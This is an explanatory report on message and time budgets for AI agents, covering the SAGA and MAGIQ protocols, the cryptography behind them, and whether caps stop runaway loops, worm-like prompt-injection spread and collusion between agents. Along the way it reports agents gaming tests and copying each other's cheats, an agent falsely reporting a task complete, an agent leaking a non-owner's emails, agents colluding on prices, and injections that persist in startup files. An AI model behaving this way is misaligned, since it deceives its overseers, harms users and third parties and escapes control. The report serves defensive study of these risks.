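# Communication budgets for AI agents: limiting messages and time on delegated tasks, and enforcing the limits cryptographically

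## What a communication budget is

A communication budget limits how much an AI agent may communicate with other agents while it works on a task, and for how long. An AI agent here is a program built around a language model that plans and acts on behalf of its owner. Before the work begins, the owner sets a maximum number of messages (Q) and a maximum length of time (Δ). Once the agent reaches either limit, the conversation is supposed to stop, even if the task is unfinished.

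The rest of this report uses one example. A user asks a travel-planning agent to arrange a trip and gives it a budget of 40 messages and 30 minutes. The planner can't do much alone, so it has to talk to three helper agents, one each for flights, the hotel and the calendar. The budget covers all three conversations together.

### Users, agents and delegation

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a security architecture for agents, defines terms that apply to most of this subject. A user owns one or more agents and assigns them tasks, and each agent acts under one user's authority. A task is a sequence of actions that an agent must plan and carry out to reach the user's goal, which may include contacting other agents. An agent that receives a task and contacts several others to complete it, such as the travel planner, is an orchestrator.

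Coding tools already work this way. *MS-Eval (2026)*, a benchmark for delegation, describes a pattern supported by Claude Code, Codex and Cursor in which a main agent breaks a job into sub-tasks, gives each to a sub-agent with its own context window and a short list of permitted tools, and collects the results. The main agent decides how to split the job as it works and may launch no sub-agents or several rounds of them, so whoever writes the budget has to guess how many conversations the task will need. *Bounded Agents (2026)* raises two security concerns. An agent's next action depends on text it has just read, including documents and messages from unvetted sources. Sub-agents may also delegate further, which makes every agent in the chain a possible point of attack.

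The sub-agents inside a coding tool usually answer to one user. Budgets matter more when the agents have different owners, as when Alice's calendar agent contacts Bob's to arrange a meeting (an example from Syros and colleagues). The flight and hotel agents may well belong to companies the traveller has never dealt with. The traveller can't inspect or reconfigure them, but can still control what the planner sends them and for how long. The planner also acts on the traveller's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation (2026)* stresses that delegation hands over authority and responsibility as well as work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

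### Messages, sessions and composed sessions

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed scheme for enforcing such budgets. The scheme counts task messages ("task-msg"), which are structured messages that combine an intent, data, context and a header containing cryptographic values, so that the receiving agent can understand, check and act on the request. "Find two nights near the conference centre for under 200 a night" would be one task message, and the reply listing three hotels would be another, regardless of the length of either.

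Syros and colleagues had two agents running GPT-4.1-mini schedule a half-hour meeting, which took ten messages, five from each side. The first agent asked about Tuesday. Nine o'clock clashed with one calendar and noon with the other, but two o'clock worked. The first agent then asked for an email address, and had to ask again when the second confirmed the time without giving one. The tenth message only marked the task as finished. In another test, two agents running GPT-4.1 put together an expense report in five messages. At the calendar agents' rate of five messages each, the planner would send about 15 messages to its three helpers, so a budget of 40 leaves a fair amount of room for mistakes and repeated questions.

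A session (MAGIQ's "A-session") is one budgeted exchange between two agents. The initiator opens the session, and the responder answers. Each agent has its own budget, and the session uses the smaller one. For example, if the planner may send 10 messages in a session but the hotel agent's owner allows only 6, the session's message budget is 6. The same rule applies to time when both agents follow the protocol. The session ends when either agent exhausts a budget or the initiator closes it.

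A composed session ("C-session") is the set of all sessions that an orchestrator opens for one task, one after another or at the same time, under a single total budget. The planner might set aside 20 messages for flights, 10 for the hotel and 10 for the calendar. Those shares can't add up to more than 40. The minutes set aside can add up to more than the half hour, because sessions can run at the same time. Three 25-minute sessions fit if the planner opens them all within the first five minutes.

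If the hotel agent consults a payment agent before it replies, those messages don't count towards the planner's total of 40. They fall under whatever budget the hotel agent's owner has set, if there is one. Avizheh and colleagues analyse only one hop, from orchestrator to helper, on the grounds that longer chains would make the analysis very complex. That is a reasonable limit for a proof, but delegation in practice goes beyond one hop.

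The word "task" has a different meaning here than in Agent2Agent (A2A), the open standard that Google released in 2025 for delegating work between agents. In A2A, a task is a unit of work with its own identifier and state, which one agent hands to another (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The trip would probably become three or more A2A tasks, but here it is one task because the user gave one instruction and set one budget.

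### The four limits

MAGIQ enforces four separate limits. The Provider, a registry service that identifies agents and authorises one to contact another, does some of the checking. The planner's numbers are illustrative.

| Limit | For the travel planner | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may contact whom | Flights, hotel and calendar agents only | The Provider, before it releases an agent's contact details |
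| How many sessions | Five with the hotel agent | The Provider, with a counter for each pair of agents |
| How many messages per session | 10 to the hotel agent | The agent at the other end, using a hash chain (a series of values that the sender reveals one per message) |
| How long | 30 minutes for the whole trip | The agents themselves, by the clock |

Users write the first two limits together, as rules. A rule may name one agent or use a pattern. For example, a pattern rule could let any email agent from a particular company's domain open at most 10 sessions. When several rules match, the most specific one applies, even if a broader rule is more generous. In an example from Syros and colleagues, Alice's calendar agent matches three rules with allowances of 15, 10 and 25, and it gets 15 because that rule names it exactly. In MAGIQ, both owners set a limit, and the Provider starts its counter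 at the lower one.

The second and third limits multiply. An agent that may open 20 sessions with a partner and send 10 messages in each can send that partner 200 messages, and each additional partner on its contact list raises the total. Someone who reads only the per-session limit will badly underestimate how many messages the agent can send. Setting a limit on total messages for the whole task prevents this.

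Budgets that cover a whole task are a recent addition. In SAGA (2025), the receiving agent issued a token with an expiry time and a request quota, so the limits protected only the receiving side. MAGIQ (2026), which shares two authors with SAGA, extended budgets to both sides of a session and to all the sessions of a task, using cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

### Why encrypted transport does not supply these limits

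Agents in both systems already talk over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also protects ordinary web traffic. It would be convenient if TLS could also enforce the limits. The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, from July 2026, gives the protocol's purpose as providing a secure channel between two endpoints. The channel authenticates the server and, optionally, the client, hides the content from everyone else, and exposes any tampering on the way. TLS is independent of the application, so it can carry a web page, a bank transfer or a hotel enquiry.

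Because of this independence, TLS has no suitable unit to count. It splits traffic into records, whose boundaries need not match those of task messages. A long list of hotels can fill many records, while a few short replies can share one. Counting connections doesn't work either, because a MAGIQ session can outlast a TLS connection and resume on a new one. An agent could therefore escape a per-connection limit by reconnecting.

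TLS protects two endpoints from outsiders. An attacker who takes over the planner also gets its keys, so TLS authenticates and encrypts the planner's thousandth message to the hotel agent just as it did the first. TLS does have usage limits, but they restrict how much data a single key may safely protect. An endpoint that approaches a limit switches to a new key and continues sending.

Protocols designed for agents sit above TLS and come closer to supporting a budget. A2A defines both tasks and messages, which a budget could count. But Avizheh and colleagues point out that neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a mechanism to enforce policies on what agents exchange. A budget needs a separate layer that works on task messages and that the other party can check.

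### The cryptography a budget relies on

That layer uses four standard tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same output. The usual choice is SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. In hexadecimal, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Protocols rely mainly on two properties of hash functions. Nobody should be able to find an input that produces a given output (pre-image resistance), and nobody should be able to find two different inputs with the same output (collision resistance). The first property fails if the input is easy to guess. An attacker who sees the hash of a four-digit PIN can hash all ten thousand possible PINs and compare the results, so protocols include long random values in the data they hash.

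A digital signature shows who approved a piece of data. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The traveller signs the statement "this planner may send 40 messages", and the hotel agent checks the signature with the traveller's public key. If the planner changes 40 to 400, the check fails. A signature scheme must stop even an attacker who has obtained signatures on many messages of their own choosing from producing a valid one on a new message. A2A uses signatures to protect agent cards, the public files that describe an agent and where to reach it. One known attack copies a trusted card and changes only the address, which a signature check exposes. A dishonest hotel agent can also produce a valid signature, so the client still has to decide, as Ghumare notes, whether to trust the organisation that holds the key with the work.

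A commitment lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. Suppose the hotel agent wants to settle on its lowest price before it hears the planner's offer, but keep that price hidden. It joins "180 euros" to a long random number, hashes the result and sends the hash. Later it reveals the price and the random number, and the planner hashes them again and compares. The hotel agent can't switch to 190, because it would need a second input with the same hash. The planner can't work out the price early, because it would have to guess the random number too. MAGIQ's message counting starts from a commitment like this. The sender first commits to a series of hidden values, its user signs the commitment, and each message then uses up one value.

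A message authentication code does a job similar to a signature's, but with one secret key that both parties share. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message. The receiver computes the tag again and compares the two. If somebody on the network turns "2 nights" into "20 nights", the tags no longer match. MAGIQ uses HMAC, which builds the tag from a hash function H:

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

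Here k is the key, m is the message, opad and ipad are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Tags take far less computation than signatures, so MAGIQ uses signatures to open a session and tags for the messages after that.

The drawback of this saving is that both agents hold the key, so either could have produced any given tag, and a tag that convinces the hotel agent proves nothing to a third party. Avizheh and colleagues describe a case where such proof is needed. A malicious agent asks a benign one for something that turns out to be a piece of attack code, and the benign agent's owner then has to show who made the request. They therefore attach to each message one of the committed values, which can be traced back to a user's signature. This is good evidence that the sender used one message from its budget. It is less clear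 that it proves what the message said, because after the opening message only the shared-key tag ties the text to the sender.

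## Using a limit to stop runaway activity and the spread of compromise

Avizheh and colleagues argue for letting users limit messages and time because this caps what an agent can cost its owner and gives some protection against denial of service, where a flood of requests keeps an agent from doing useful work. A limit might also slow an attack that spreads from one agent to the next, since the attacker needs messages to reach each new victim. There is a strong case for using limits to stop runaway activity, provided the limit covers a whole task. The case for using them to contain a spreading attack is weaker because it depends on how often a single message succeeds in compromising an agent.

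### Loops between agents

Two agents can keep a conversation going indefinitely if each answers every message and neither has been told when to stop. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tried to cause this in *Agents of Chaos*, using agents with email, chat, a file system and a command line. Someone who owned neither Ash nor Flux told the two agents to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept going for about an hour, designing a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, before they shut down the scheduled jobs behind the exchange.

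In another attempt in the same study, Ash's job was to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and to check whether it had gone stale. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. A 40-message budget would have ended the relay after 40 replies from each agent, but it would not have stopped the scripts, because they sent no messages.

Loops in working systems have reportedly run for much longer, though the accounts are less reliable. In *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, Okodi describes a research system in which two of four agents sent each other clarification requests for eleven days. The dashboards showed no errors, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill. If the cost grew evenly, it was about $178 an hour, and a 30-minute limit would have stopped the loop at about $89. The source is a blog post,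 and retellings disagree about how the bill grew, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

A limit also needs a component that can halt the agent. In *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that a research agent looped for 92 hours despite a spending cap. Cruder limits sometimes work better. *What happens when an AI agent gets stuck in an infinite loop* describes a timeout that ended two failed tasks after exactly 600 seconds, including one stuck in a loop of tool calls.

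*400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight* describes a loop that kept opening new agent sessions for 15 hours. Each session loaded a large set of starting instructions, did a little work and closed without exceeding its own limit. The limits worked as configured but did not stop the loop. A per-session limit on the travel planner would not stop a loop like this either.

### Delegation that branches

Delegation can run away without any loop. Suppose an agent hands work to 5 sub-agents, each of those hands work to 5 more, and this continues for 4 levels. The number of sub-agents is

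5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780

Starting each sub-agent takes at least one message, so the full tree takes at least 780 messages. If the whole tree shares one budget of 40, then even if the agents use every message to start sub-agents, they can start only the 5 at the first level, the 25 at the second and 10 at the third. In practice they would start fewer, because the work itself also takes messages.

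Now suppose every agent gets a fresh budget of 40 messages instead. Starting 5 sub-agents uses only 5 of them, so no agent comes close to its limit and all 780 sub-agents start. The 156 agents that delegate (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) may send 6,240 messages between them, and the 625 at the bottom may send another 25,000. A fifth level would add 3,125 agents, with every agent still within its limit. A smaller budget per agent doesn't help much, because any budget of 5 or more lets the tree keep growing. A total that passes down through every level stops the growth, because the messages one sub-agent uses are no longer available to the others.

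Agents can flood a system with requests without sending each other messages. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They started background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. A budget on task messages would not have limited these requests unless the queue counted each one as a message.

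### How a message cap could slow an attack

Prompt injection is text that an agent receives as data but follows as an instruction. If the text includes an instruction to send it to other agents, one compromised agent can compromise others, much as a computer worm copies itself between machines.

A simple model shows where a message cap comes in. A compromised agent has c contacts and sends k messages to each. Every message has the same chance q of compromising the agent that receives it. The chance that all k messages to one contact fail is (1 − q)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Multiplying by the number of contacts gives the expected number of new compromises:

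R = c(1 − (1 − q)^k)

Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number. If it is above 1, each compromised agent replaces itself with more than one other on average and the attack can grow. Below 1, it dies out. With five contacts and a 5% chance per message, the figures are:

| Messages allowed to each contact | Chance of compromising a given contact | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.71 |
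| 4 | 19% | 0.93 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.01 |

Cutting the cap from ten messages to three therefore moves the attack from above the threshold to below it. With ten messages (R = 2.01), the fifth round alone brings an average of about 32 new compromises. With three (R = 0.71), the expected total over all rounds is about 3.5, including the agent where the attack began. Even with ten messages, about 11% of attacks would die out by chance in the early rounds.

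This reasoning has a precedent in network security. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) models internet worms as a branching process of this kind and uses the model to derive an automatic strategy for containing a worm in its early stages.

In the model with five contacts, tightening a cap of ten messages per contact can bring R below 1 only if q is between about 2.2% and 20%. If q is lower, R is already below 1 at ten messages per contact. One message per contact gives R = 5q, so R stays above 1 even under that cap once q exceeds 20%. Reducing the number of contacts always lowers R proportionally.

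All of this assumes that q stays fixed, that messages succeed or fail independently, and that the contacts aren't already compromised. The experiments cast doubt on all three assumptions.

### How often attacks succeed

*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. The attack message gets an agent to write malicious instructions into a configuration file that loads at every start, and the agent then sends the instructions to other agents it meets. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the results, reports that a single message could start the infection and that 63% of attacks succeeded from end to end, in an experiment with five language models and 2,250 trials.

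If one message succeeded at that rate, five contacts would give R = 3.15, and R would stay below 1 only for an agent with a single contact. The true per-message rate is lower, because the attack used a multi-turn exchange with automatic retries, which raised success substantially for several models. A message cap would cut off those retries. But running each agent in a temporary sandbox, so that it couldn't write to the real configuration file, reduced the full chain of infection to zero without limiting messages.

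*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and instructions that agents adopt and then pass on. In one set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so the idea could survive only in their files. Agents that had stored it in a file loaded at every start infected 55% of the agents they met, compared with 17% for agents that had stored it elsewhere. According to the paper, if each meeting has a chance p of passing the idea on, the idea tends to spread once agents meet more than 1/p others, so at 55% two meetings are enough.

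Compromise could also spread in a very short meeting. In one published transcript, an agent adopted the infected agent's instructions after receiving two messages, one offering to share a "protocol" and the other containing the full text. A cap of three messages would have let both through.

The results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions almost stopped the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no very successful case on Moltbook, a social network for agents. In a separate test with a team of six coding agents, they let the infected agent reach only one teammate instead of all five. Far fewer agents adopted the idea, because it could reach the others only if that teammate passed it on. This gives some support for limiting contacts,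 although the researchers had developed these messages for the fully connected team.

### Whether repeated exposure adds up

If exposures act independently, ten should have much more effect than three. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. Reward hacking means passing an automated check without doing the work that the check should measure. The researchers trained coding agents that did this, gave other agents 3, 5 or 10 of the cheating agents' passing submissions as references, and counted how often the other agents cheated too. The last column below is a forecast from the result for 3 submissions, assuming that each submission has the same independent chance of making an agent cheat.

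| Model that read the code | Cheated after 3 | After 5 | After 10 | Forecast for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3% |

Only Opus 4.7 comes close to the simple model's forecast. For Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, most of the effect appears within three submissions, so a cap that cut exposure from ten submissions to three would achieve little. For Qwen3-235B, the same cap would achieve more than forecast. These agents read shared code, not conversational messages, but the question of how much a cap helps applies to any cap, and the answer seems to depend on the AI model.

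The risk that a model cheats can also change during a conversation. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt. When that attempt failed the test and the model received the error output, it went on to cheat in 14.5% of cases after 3 shared submissions and 24.9% after 10. A cap that ends the exchange early might therefore help.

Hu and colleagues derive their own threshold, which takes honest work into account. Suppose an agent reads k submissions, has a chance θ of cheating when exactly one of them is a cheat, and passes the test honestly with chance u when none are. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing work is multiplied by R = kθ/u at each step. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so the same tendency to cheat can fade on easy tasks and spread on hard ones, where honest passes are scarce. Reading fewer submissions lowers R in proportion if θ stays the same, but θ may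 rise because a single cheat could be more persuasive beside less honest work.

### Vaid's experiments on teams and networks

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' code from the previous round, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

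Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the file showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

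Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, against 32% of those that started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. A budget that ends a session could therefore reduce this carryover somewhat if a fresh agent handles the next session.

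Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent worked on a problem for five rounds and read six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of that size. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the chance of spread depends on the task as well as the model.

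No experiment capped the number of messages, and every agent in the networks read exactly six neighbours. Teams had either 4 or 16 members, which changes how much code each agent could read, but the main results combine the two sizes. The nearest thing to a test of volume is an experiment that varied how many accepted cheats appeared in the file:

| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
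| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Nearly all of the effect comes from the first cheat, so a cap that reduced an agent's exposure from three cheats to one would barely have helped.

Messages between agents also reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two warnings. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. Warnings worked much less well once the file had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% still cheated. A tight message budget would restrict these warnings too, so it could make the spread worse. An owner could avoid this by letting agents send safety warnings outside the budget, though an attacker could then disguise malicious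 text as a warning.

### Routes that a message count misses

A message budget limits how many messages an agent sends, but the spread of an attack also depends on how many agents read each message. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) calculates R, the expected number of readers who obey a message and pass it on, by multiplying the number of readers by the chance that each one does so. In one simulated stock market, agents share a forum where everyone reads every post, so a post would use only one message of its author's budget however many agents read it. Even with the most resistant model in the comparison, R crosses the threshold for spread once the forum has more than ten agents.

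Attacks can also travel through ordinary files. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants could not contact one another, but their users exchanged documents. A poisoned document put instructions into an assistant's memory, and the assistant copied them into documents it wrote later. In simulations with 30 agents, the attack reached 60% to 100% of them, depending on the model and scenario. Agents infected early passed the attack to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The main version of the attack relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, to restore the malicious text in each new document. A message cap would not have limited the spread, because the assistants sent each other no messages, but blocking unapproved outside services would have stopped that version.

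Individual agents also differed widely from the average. In those simulations, 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. One file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. An equal cap would barely restrict most agents, and the owner would limit the spread more by restricting the few whose work many others read.

Contacts may also fail together. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often act alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new code branch the same name. If the planner's three helpers run on one model, a message that fools the flight agent will probably fool the hotel and calendar agents too. The average number of new compromises stays the same, but it becomes more likely that either none of the helpers or all of them are compromised.

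### When the budget renews

The most serious weakness of these budgets is that most of them reset with each task. A user who gives the planner 40 messages per trip and books 20 trips has allowed 800 messages. Fortune (2026) reported on a chief executive whose prepaid AI account added another $1,000 whenever it ran out. The balance limited his spending between refills, but he discovered the total only afterwards.

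In the spread model, renewing the message limit for each task quickly undoes its benefit. With five contacts, a 5% chance per message and three messages to each contact, R is 0.71 for a single task. If the agent stays compromised through a second task, it will have sent six messages to each contact, and R is 1.32. After four tasks, R is 2.30. The cap therefore works only if somebody finds and cleans the agent before its second task. That may be difficult, since the *AgentWorm* instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this, and an infected document can reinfect an agent after its owner wipes its memory.

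Slowing an attack still helps if somebody is watching. Syros and colleagues state that one goal of SAGA is to shorten the time in which a compromised agent can do harm. Each access token limits harm in the short term, because when it runs out the agent has to fetch a new one-time key from the Provider to get another. The receiving agent's owner limits the total harm by deciding how many keys each sender may have. The compromised agent's owner can also deactivate it in the meantime. This protection has a gap if one attacker can obtain several identities, because each identity could then have its own allowance. Avizheh and colleagues consider it possible for an attacker to obtain several identities by copying a corrupted agent.

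Even a strict limit on total messages doesn't prevent harm that fits into one message. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash gave someone other than its owner a file listing 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person. A message budget would have counted this as one reply.

A lifetime message limit low enough to contain an attack may be too low for the agent to do its work. If each message has a 5% chance of compromising its recipient, an agent with five contacts can send each one at most four messages to keep R below 1. The two calendar agents that Syros and colleagues tested needed five messages each to arrange one meeting. The travel planner has only three contacts, so it could send each one seven messages, enough to arrange one meeting but not two.

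## Using a limit to hinder coordination between agents

An owner might also use a message budget to stop agents from acting together against somebody's interests. Suppose the planner asks two competing hotel agents for quotes. If those agents agree not to undercut each other, the traveller pays more, even though no attacker has taken over either one. The argument for a limit has three steps:

1. Agents need an agreement to do harm together.
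2. They need to exchange messages to reach an agreement.
3. A cap on messages therefore makes harmful joint action harder.

The first two steps often fail for agents built on language models. The third is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. Published experiments compare agents with and without communication, but none appears to have varied a hard cap on the number of messages between agents that could gain by colluding.

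Also, only the hotels' owners could limit the messages between the two hotel agents, and they have little reason to do so because they gain from the higher price.

### High prices without messages

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines tacit collusion as competitors settling on the same strategy only by watching one another. In explicit collusion, they discuss their strategy openly.

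In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), language models set prices for four competing firms over 200 periods and could not send messages. Each model saw every firm's recent prices and its own sales and profit, and was told to maximise long-run profit. With a cost of 1.00 per unit, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Every firm had a strong reason to undercut the others. If three charged the monopoly price and the fourth dropped to 1.50, the fourth's profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 per period.

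Four firms running Claude Haiku 4.5 nevertheless captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72% and a DeepSeek model 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. These were each company's cheapest models, with reasoning off or at the minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

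Simpler software has had similar effects in real markets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit channel for communication. Lee notes that in markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software.

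High prices don't necessarily mean that the firms have even a tacit agreement. Economists usually say that a cartel holds together because its members punish anyone who cheats. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, looked for this punishment by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's next moves in the two versions. If both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, the other should cut its price in response if it is enforcing a cartel.

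Of nine language-model agents that played the pricing game without extra training, only one punished a price cut. Many of the others seemed to follow fixed habits. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, Qwen3-8B scored 1.86. Multiplying the currency unit by ten lowered its score to 0.98, although the competition hadn't changed. A message cap is meant to hinder agreement between agents, so it can't prevent high prices that come from fixed habits instead.

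Other changes do lower prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. The set-ups differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

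Instructions also affect the prices that agents set. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which planting worries about price wars in the agents' reasoning raised prices.

### Copies that choose alike

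The second step of the argument assumes that agents must exchange messages to agree on anything, but people can often agree without communicating. Two friends who have to meet in a city but can't contact each other may both go to the main railway station, because it is the obvious choice. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. Copies of one language model have the same training, so the same option is likely to stand out to all of them.

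*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measured how often language models and people make the same choice. When told only to pick an option, language models matched 58% of the time and people 14%. When rewarded for matching, they did so 72% and 31% of the time, respectively.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found a less consistent advantage over people. The models often matched or beat people, but they did worse when the obvious answer depended on local culture. Drawing all the models from one family improved their results, but more reasoning didn't.

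*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) tested whether copies of a model could use focal points to break a rule together. The copies took a quiz in which each had only some of the answers, and they were told not to share them. They could communicate only through a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so two copies could share an answer only if they both chose the same page. Across five models, copies obtained 17% of their missing answers this way in groups of 2 and 56% in groups of 128. In the largest groups, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% depending on the model.

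The copies settled on the same wiki page without sending each other a message. Their collusion still involved communication, because they exchanged information once they had found the page, but a budget that counts task messages would not include wiki edits.

Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average of the corresponding single-model groups, because the models preferred different pages. An owner could hinder this kind of coordination by using a variety of models. Mixing models is less reliable against collusion on prices. In Lee's markets, mixtures that included Gemini were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, while mixtures that included Claude were less collusive.

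### How much a channel for messages adds

Agents that can coordinate silently might still coordinate better with messages. Economists call messages that are free to send and bind nobody "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the theory, which holds that cheap talk can be informative when the parties' interests are sufficiently aligned.

Competing sellers have partly opposed interests. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) analyses a market in which each firm knows only its own demand. Every firm gains when its rivals charge more, so it has a reason to send whatever message would raise their prices. In this model, messages can be informative only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. But *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites experiments by Fonseca and Normann in which human subjects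 used communication to sustain collusion even where the theory ruled it out.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers running GPT-4.1 traded with five buyers for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the sellers $80 and was worth $100 to the buyers. In half of the 20 sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round.

| | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total seller profit (95% interval) |
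|---|---|---|
| With messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| Without messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |

Sellers that could talk showed more intent to coordinate in their written reasoning and asked for higher prices. But the intervals for trade prices overlap, and these sellers earned less on average, probably because their higher asking prices lost them sales. *Colosseum* (2026) distinguishes collusion that agents discuss from collusion that changes the result. The auction provides good evidence that the sellers discussed collusion but weak evidence that it changed the result.

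Pressure from the chief executive had a larger effect on prices than the channel did. When the chief executive threatened in a message to shut down sellers that failed to maintain healthy margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26. In another condition, an overseer watched the messages and could restrict them to five characters if it detected collusion. The price fell to $86.24, but the sellers had also been warned that they could lose their trading licence, so the effect of the restriction alone is unknown. With both the overseer and the chief executive's threat, the price was $96.16.

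*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) found a clearer benefit from talking. Two agents running Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The experiment reversed 10% of moves at random, so an agent couldn't be sure whether a betrayal was deliberate. After both had betrayed each other, agents with no special instructions returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them.

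Two sellers colluding to keep prices high face the same kind of dilemma, and their cooperation harms the buyer. A message cap would make it harder for them to resume colluding after their agreement breaks down, but it would equally hinder two honest agents trying to recover from a misunderstanding.

The same researchers also provide some of the best evidence for restricting messages. They placed one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones in a game where all four had to maintain a shared resource. Without messages, the deceptive agent earned 3.76 per round and the others earned 2.14 each. With messages, it earned 7.13 and the others earned 1.38 each. The channel helped the deceptive agent exploit its partners, who could not exclude it from the benefits of their work.

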